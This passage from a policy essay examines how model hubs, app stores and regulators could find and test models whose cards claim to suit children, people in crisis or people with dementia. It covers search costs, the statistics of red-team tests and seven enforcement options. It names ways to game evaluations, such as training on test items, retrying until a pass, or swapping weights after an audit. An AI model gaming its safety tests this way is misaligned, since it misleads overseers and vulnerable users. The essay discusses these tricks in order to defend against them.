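One person working full time would need about 12 weeks. The filter would miss 98 real claims.

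Most of the 470 hours would go on false alarms, and that share would rise if claims were rarer. If only 0.2% of the models made a claim, the filter would still flag about 2,130 cards, and only 8% of them would contain a real one.

### How a real search went

The closest real example is a search for software engineering models. González, Franch and colleagues (2025), in *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities*, searched the hub for 146 task names, such as "code generation". Their latest search, in May 2026, covered the cards, tags and linked paper abstracts of 2,929,425 models. Removing common false matches and near-identical cards left 18,117 models. They then used Google's Gemini to screen each entry and kept 5,027 (28%), close to the 31% assumed above.

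Gemini also classified models fairly reliably. On 366 models that people had labelled, its labels agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Han and Takahashi used a similar method to choose the fine-tunes they tested. A keyword filter cut about 2,700 models to 1,300, and a language model then answered four yes-or-no questions about each card. If a language model kept 95% of the real claims in the calculation above and 5% of the false alarms, people would have about 930 cards to read, which would take 156 hours.

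A search for suitability claims would probably return false matches, as González and colleagues' searches did. Their search for "verification" matched models that recognise speakers' voices, and "use case generation" matched a standard passage about risks in many Gemma cards. A search for "child" would find many warnings about child abuse material. A search in English would also miss a Hebrew card that recommends a model for anxious teenagers.

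About a third of the hub's models have no model card to search. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports a median length of 238 words for the cards that exist, so a ten-minute review would leave time to try a few prompts. In an earlier search, González and colleagues found that only 52% of the matching models had a distinct card, so a reviewer could often decide on several models at once.

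Under the same assumptions, the filter would flag about 85,000 of the 2.9 million models, and reading their cards would take one person nearly eight years. Keeping up with new uploads is easier. Users add 3,100 models each day, and the filter would flag about 89 of them. Reading those cards would take 15 hours, compared with 520 hours for reviewing every new model.

### What 300 good answers show

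After finding a claim, someone has to test it. Even if a tester sends Card A's storyteller 300 messages that a child might write and finds no bad answers, the model may still give some.

If a model answers badly with probability p, and the messages are independent, the chance of no bad answers in n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of giving 300 good answers in a row. After 300 good answers and no bad ones, a tester can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but can't be confident that it is much lower. In general, after n good answers and no bad ones, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Drug safety specialists use it for side effects that didn't appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety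 signals*.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what the rule means for AI tests. To have at most a 5% chance of passing a model with a given failure rate, a tester needs this many messages:

| True failure rate | Messages needed, all answered well |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Kaur concludes that small tests are useful for finding common failures but nearly useless for rare ones. Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on the use. If children sent the storyteller 5,000 messages a year about bullying, abuse or self-harm, that rate would mean 50 bad answers.

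The calculation is also too optimistic if the messages resemble each other. Suppose the 300 messages are 30 situations, each worded in ten ways, and the answers within each group have a slight correlation of 0.1. By the standard correction, which Kaur calls rough, the 300 messages then count as only about 158 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 1.9%.

The messages also have to resemble what users write. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. A student who imagines what a sad six-year-old would type may also write unrealistic messages. A tester can check whether the messages are hard enough by first sending them to a model known to answer badly. If that model passes, the messages are too easy.

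Requiring a perfect score would also reject some fairly good models. A model that fails on 0.2% of messages would fail a 300-message test 45% of the time. Its uploader would reasonably want to try again, but retries also help bad models pass. With new messages each time, a model that fails on 1% of messages has about a 63% chance of at least one perfect score in 20 attempts. Publishing only that score would mislead people even though the result was real, so someone other than the uploader should run the test or record every attempt.

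### What testing 979 models would take

A tester would also need several answers to each message, because a model's answers vary. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), judging an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by one answer per prompt gave a different result from the majority of 20 answers for about 7.5% of prompts. Using three answers cut this to 5%. Testing 979 models with 300 messages each, and three answers to each message, would require 881,100 answers. The repeats make each verdict more reliable, but they don't count as extra messages under the rule of three.

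If each answer took five seconds to generate on an H100 processor rented for $2 an hour, generating them all would take about 1,220 hours and cost $2,450. A language model could then mark the answers, and people could check 5% of them. At a minute each, those checks would take 734 hours, so people's time would cost far more than the processor.

The marking model would have to stay the same, because Sprigler and colleagues found that newer marking models gave lower marks to identical answers. If a company withdrew the marking model and a newer one replaced it, a storytelling model that passed in March could fail in June without having changed.

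Tests that use single messages also miss problems that develop during a conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes an automatic test in which a model plays a vulnerable user. Each of nine chatbots had 90 conversations of about ten turns, three for each of 30 user profiles. Testing 979 models this way would take 88,110 conversations. The model that played the user, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is commercial, so the tester would also have to pay to use it. Even if all 90 of a chatbot's conversations went well, the tester could conclude from the rule of three only that, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3.3% of such conversations go wrong.

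Expert review would cost even more. In July 2026, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies, researchers and patient advocates, published a voluntary guide and a *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for generative AI wellness apps (CHAI, 2026). In one of the framework's methods, clinicians score a chatbot's answers in 100 scenarios, partly on whether the chatbot detects risk and suggests the right help. At two minutes an answer, scoring 979 models would take one clinician about 3,260 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work.

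CHAI also lists methods that would suit Card B's "CBT companion". One scores how accurately a chatbot uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, on a scale from 0 to 5. Another checks whether its answers stay safe when the same crisis is described in different words. A third, VERA-MH, is an open-source test from the company Spring Health. It simulates conversations with people who may be suicidal and scores whether the chatbot notices the risk, asks about it and guides them to human care. One of its creators, Kate Bentley, was a member of the CHAI group that included it.

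CHAI states that many of these methods have no agreed pass mark, so a start-up could run every test and still not know whether its model was good enough. CHAI also warns developers against using a test in a new context without validating it again. The guidance in CHAI's *Wellness Applications* covers only adults. Testers could use Arif and colleagues' benchmark for children, but someone would have to write a test for people with dementia.

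### Seven ways to act on the results

Governments and hubs could act on suitability claims in several ways. These differ mainly in who does the work and how easily an uploader can avoid them.

| Option | Main cost | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave buyers to judge | Buyers' time | There is nothing to evade |
| Standard safety card | The uploader's time | Tick the boxes without testing |
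| Evidence when a card makes a claim | Tests of about 979 models | Delete the claim |
| Warning or gate until someone has tested the model | Sorting the cards | Upload a copy under another name |
| Automatic testing by the hub | Computing and human spot checks | Train the model on the test questions |
| Prior approval | Months of work per model | Delete the claim or use another hub |
| Random audits and incident reports | Depends on the sample size | Change the model after the audit |

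#### Leaving buyers to judge

The easiest approach for uploaders and hubs would be to give buyers better information and let them decide. CHAI's *Use Case Work Groups* describes its work on a consumer "nutrition label" for chatbots that give general health advice. But Chae and colleagues cite research showing that mandatory disclosures, including nutrition labels and privacy notices, often fail to inform people.

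The label would have the same problem with vulnerable users. CHAI's own wellness framework advises against assuming that users understand AI's limits or can manage their own safety. A label would be much more useful to a developer choosing a model for a children's app than to a six-year-old or a parent who sees only the finished toy.

#### Standard safety cards

Chae and colleagues proposed a standard safety card at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026. An uploader would disclose which models shaped the new one, how developers trained it to be safe, what they found in testing and how it is known to fail. The card would fill one of the gaps on Card A, because the student would have to disclose that a larger chatbot wrote the training stories.

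The template also has checklists for medical advice, self-harm and child safety, but none for dementia. The child-safety list has boxes for refusing to sexualise minors, refusing to help someone harm a child, using age-appropriate filters and having tested for child safety. The student could truthfully tick the first two and still have a storyteller that responds badly when a child mentions being hit. Numerical safety scores are optional because Chae and colleagues consider a model's origins more informative than benchmarks.

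That priority makes sense for a company choosing a base model, but a family needs the numbers more, because knowing that a storytelling model was built from Gemma doesn't show how often it frightens children.

Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers may describe their models too favourably, so they suggest outside audits and checks by the hub. In response to the research on failed disclosures, they say that model cards are for technically capable readers, but Card A is written for parents.

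A hub could automatically check whether each model card has the expected sections. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) evaluated 100 Hugging Face cards and found that about 60% covered out-of-scope uses. But finding a sentence about safety doesn't show whether the uploader did any testing.

#### Evidence only when a card makes a claim

A hub could require evidence only from uploaders who recommend a model for a vulnerable group, which would exempt most models. The FTC already expects businesses to have evidence for their advertised claims, and a hub's policy could extend that expectation to volunteers. The uploader would publish the test messages, the number of bad answers, the test date and the exact file tested. Kaur's reporting template adds the number of answers per message and the highest failure rate consistent with the results.

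The main objection is that the uploader can delete the claim. Card A would then read "Makes up bedtime stories", and the student would not have to provide any evidence. This would still help parents, because they would no longer see an untested safety claim, but it would do little for children who already use the model.

Some uploaders would only hide the claim, which they could do by moving it into the model's name, a picture or a post on another site, or by replacing "ages 6 and up" with "for little listeners". The hub keeps a history of each card, so reviewers could look again at any model whose uploader removed the claim just after a request for evidence. A model still named "KidStory", with a teddy bear on its Space, is still being offered for children.

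CHAI instead recommends that developers set a product's limits according to how people use it, not how it is marketed. That would prevent developers from avoiding limits by deleting marketing claims, but it can't work for an offline model, because nobody but the user sees the conversations. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) proposes a smaller duty for makers of general chatbots that people use for mental health. They would have to collect little data and disclose whom they share it with. This would protect users' privacy but not improve the advice they get.

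#### Warnings and gates

A hub could put a notice on every untested model that makes a claim, such as "Nobody has tested this model with children." It could also make visitors confirm that they have read the notice, or let only approved users download the model. Chae and colleagues support requiring users to acknowledge safety information before they download a model, and Gorwa and Veale describe gating as one of the main tools hubs have developed.

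Adding the notice takes almost no work once someone has found the claim. Its effect is probably modest, because people click through notices. A gate would protect more people but would also keep out a teacher who wants to compare three storytelling models. Both measures fail if someone uploads a converted copy without the claim or the notice. The hub could reduce this problem by matching files and near-identical cards, as González and colleagues did.

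A notice that a model is untested also fits the evidence better than removal does, because without testing nobody knows whether the model is bad.

#### Automatic testing by the hub

Hugging Face already scans files for malware, and Chae and colleagues want platforms to verify safety information and award badges for it. Hugging Face could also run a few hundred test messages on each model whose card makes a claim. The computing would cost the few thousand dollars calculated above, and checking the results would cost extra. Volunteers who upload models would get a free test, and families would see results that the uploader didn't write.

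A badge could make people trust a model too much, so it should show a result, such as "No bad answers to 300 messages in English". The hub should remove the badge when the weights change. The hub would also have to decide which hidden instructions to use in its tests, since telling a model that its user is a child makes its answers much better. Testing both the bare model and the Space would show how much the student's instructions help.

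Uploaders could cheat by training on the test questions. Kaur therefore recommends that independent bodies keep some test sets under controlled access. Repeated testing still leaks information, because an uploader who is allowed to submit 50 versions can keep the one that scores best. A limit of one or two tests a month would slow this down.

#### Prior approval

Device regulators already require approval before sale for many products that claim to treat an illness, and China requires a safety assessment before a companion service launches. Requiring approval for every model claimed to be suitable for children, mental health or eldercare would in theory offer the strongest protection, because a regulator could demand trials, set conditions and refuse a bad model before anyone used it.

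Approval would also be far too slow. Germany has admitted about 14 apps a year to its directory of prescription apps, and at that rate 979 models would take about 70 years. A lighter approval would be faster but would prove less. If approval were required, most hobbyists would delete the claim or upload to another hub, and the regulator would learn less about them than under a voluntary scheme. Approval makes sense for a company selling treatment for depression, because the company has money and the claim is serious, but the cost is hard to justify for a model that tells bedtime stories.

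#### Random audits and incident reports

An independent body could test a random sample of the models rather than all of them. If it tested 100 of the 979 and found false claims on 20, the true share of models with false claims would probably lie between 12% and 28%. Nobody has even a rough estimate of that share today. Each uploader would face about a one in ten chance of an audit, which might persuade a start-up to test its model first but would hardly worry someone with a throwaway account.

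Incident reports can reveal failures that no tester thought of, such as a dementia companion that keeps reminding a widow of her husband's funeral. They are unreliable for estimating how common a failure is. Drug regulators advise against using voluntary reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs, and reports about small models would be even less complete, since many users don't know which model they are using. Chae and colleagues suggest that hubs remove or hide models that are repeatedly linked to documented misuse. One well-documented report that a counselling model encouraged suicide should be enough to trigger a test.

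An uploader could pass an audit and then replace the model, so each result should name the exact file tested.

### Who should do what, and who should pay

No option works well alone. Asking uploaders for evidence is most effective if a free test is available, and a notice is useful while they wait for the test. Random audits would then show whether the system works. The table divides this work among the bodies according to what each can see and do.

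| Body | Task | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | Find claims, request evidence, show notices and run basic tests | The hub |
| App store | Check the finished app, with its hidden instructions, and require the developer to name the model | The app's developer, through store fees |
| Regulator | Decide which claims need evidence, set pass marks and pursue businesses that make false claims | Taxpayers |
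| Independent tester | Keep secret test messages, audit a sample and investigate serious incidents | A levy on hubs and large base developers, or taxpayers |

The hub has the model cards, the files and the computers, so it can search for claims more easily than anyone else. The EU's Digital Services Act bans general monitoring duties, so the search there would have to be voluntary, but hosts can look for illegal content without losing their liability exemption just for doing so. Gorwa and Veale see hubs as a useful point of access for regulators, provided that they act carefully and proportionately.

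The app store can check the product that a child or patient will use, which the hub can't. A developer who builds an app on Card B's weights should have to supply test results for the whole app, because a new crisis filter or a changed instruction can make it safer or less safe than the model alone.

A regulator should set the pass marks, because the choice depends on how much harm society will accept. A 1% failure rate might be tolerable when the failure is a story too long for a six-year-old, but not when it is a bad reply to someone planning suicide. A regulator can also act against a company in ways that a hub can't, although it can do little about an anonymous account abroad.

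Trust depends most on the independent tester. If a start-up chose and paid its own tester, the tester would have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead assign testers and pay them from a common fund. Kaur names the evaluator METR and the UK AI Security Institute among the organisations that already run independent tests. Both concentrate on the most advanced models, and nobody does the same for little-used models, such as those with 23 downloads.

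The first round would be inexpensive. Reading the flagged cards and spot-checking the answers would take about 1,200 hours, or about $72,000 at an assumed $60 an hour, plus computing and the fees for a marking model. Writing the tests would be a separate expense. It would require child psychologists, dementia nurses and people who have been through a crisis, and could easily cost more than running the tests. Hugging Face could afford to write and run them, but smaller hubs would need to share tests.

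### Would this drive out volunteers and small languages?

Volunteers make many useful models. A team tuning a counselling model for Hebrew speakers may have one graphics card and no lawyer. If a hub demanded 300 test messages, clinical marking and a long form, the team might give up, while a company with a safety department would carry on. Most of the remaining models would be in English. Even a fair rule could have this effect, because the automatic marker may assess answers in a small language less accurately and fail good models.

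Chae and colleagues reply that clear rules reduce uncertainty for researchers, and that disclosure is a small burden compared with restrictions on use. This may be true for a university group, but it is less convincing for a hobbyist facing an eight-section template with questions about alignment methods they have never heard of.

A better reply is to keep the duty small. A volunteer who uploads a storytelling model without recommending it for children would have no duty. If the volunteer does recommend it for children, the hub would test it for free, and the model would stay online with a notice until then. The student behind Card A could comply with a few clicks. A company that earns money from the model would have to pay for its own tests.

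Exempting small languages altogether would be a mistake. A Hebrew-speaking teenager in distress deserves the same protection as an English-speaking one, and has fewer other chatbots to use. Testing small models may also matter more in these languages, because Arif and colleagues found that some of the models they tested treated children worse in Urdu than in English.

Translating the test messages would help, but a literal translation can miss how children in another country talk about being hit, or which adult they would trust. Native speakers would have to rewrite some messages and check the automatic marker on a sample. Public money or a levy would have to pay for this, because a hub has little commercial reason to start with a language of two million speakers. Until such tests exist, a notice that nobody has tested the model in that language is fairer than a failing score from a marker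 that doesn't mark the language well.
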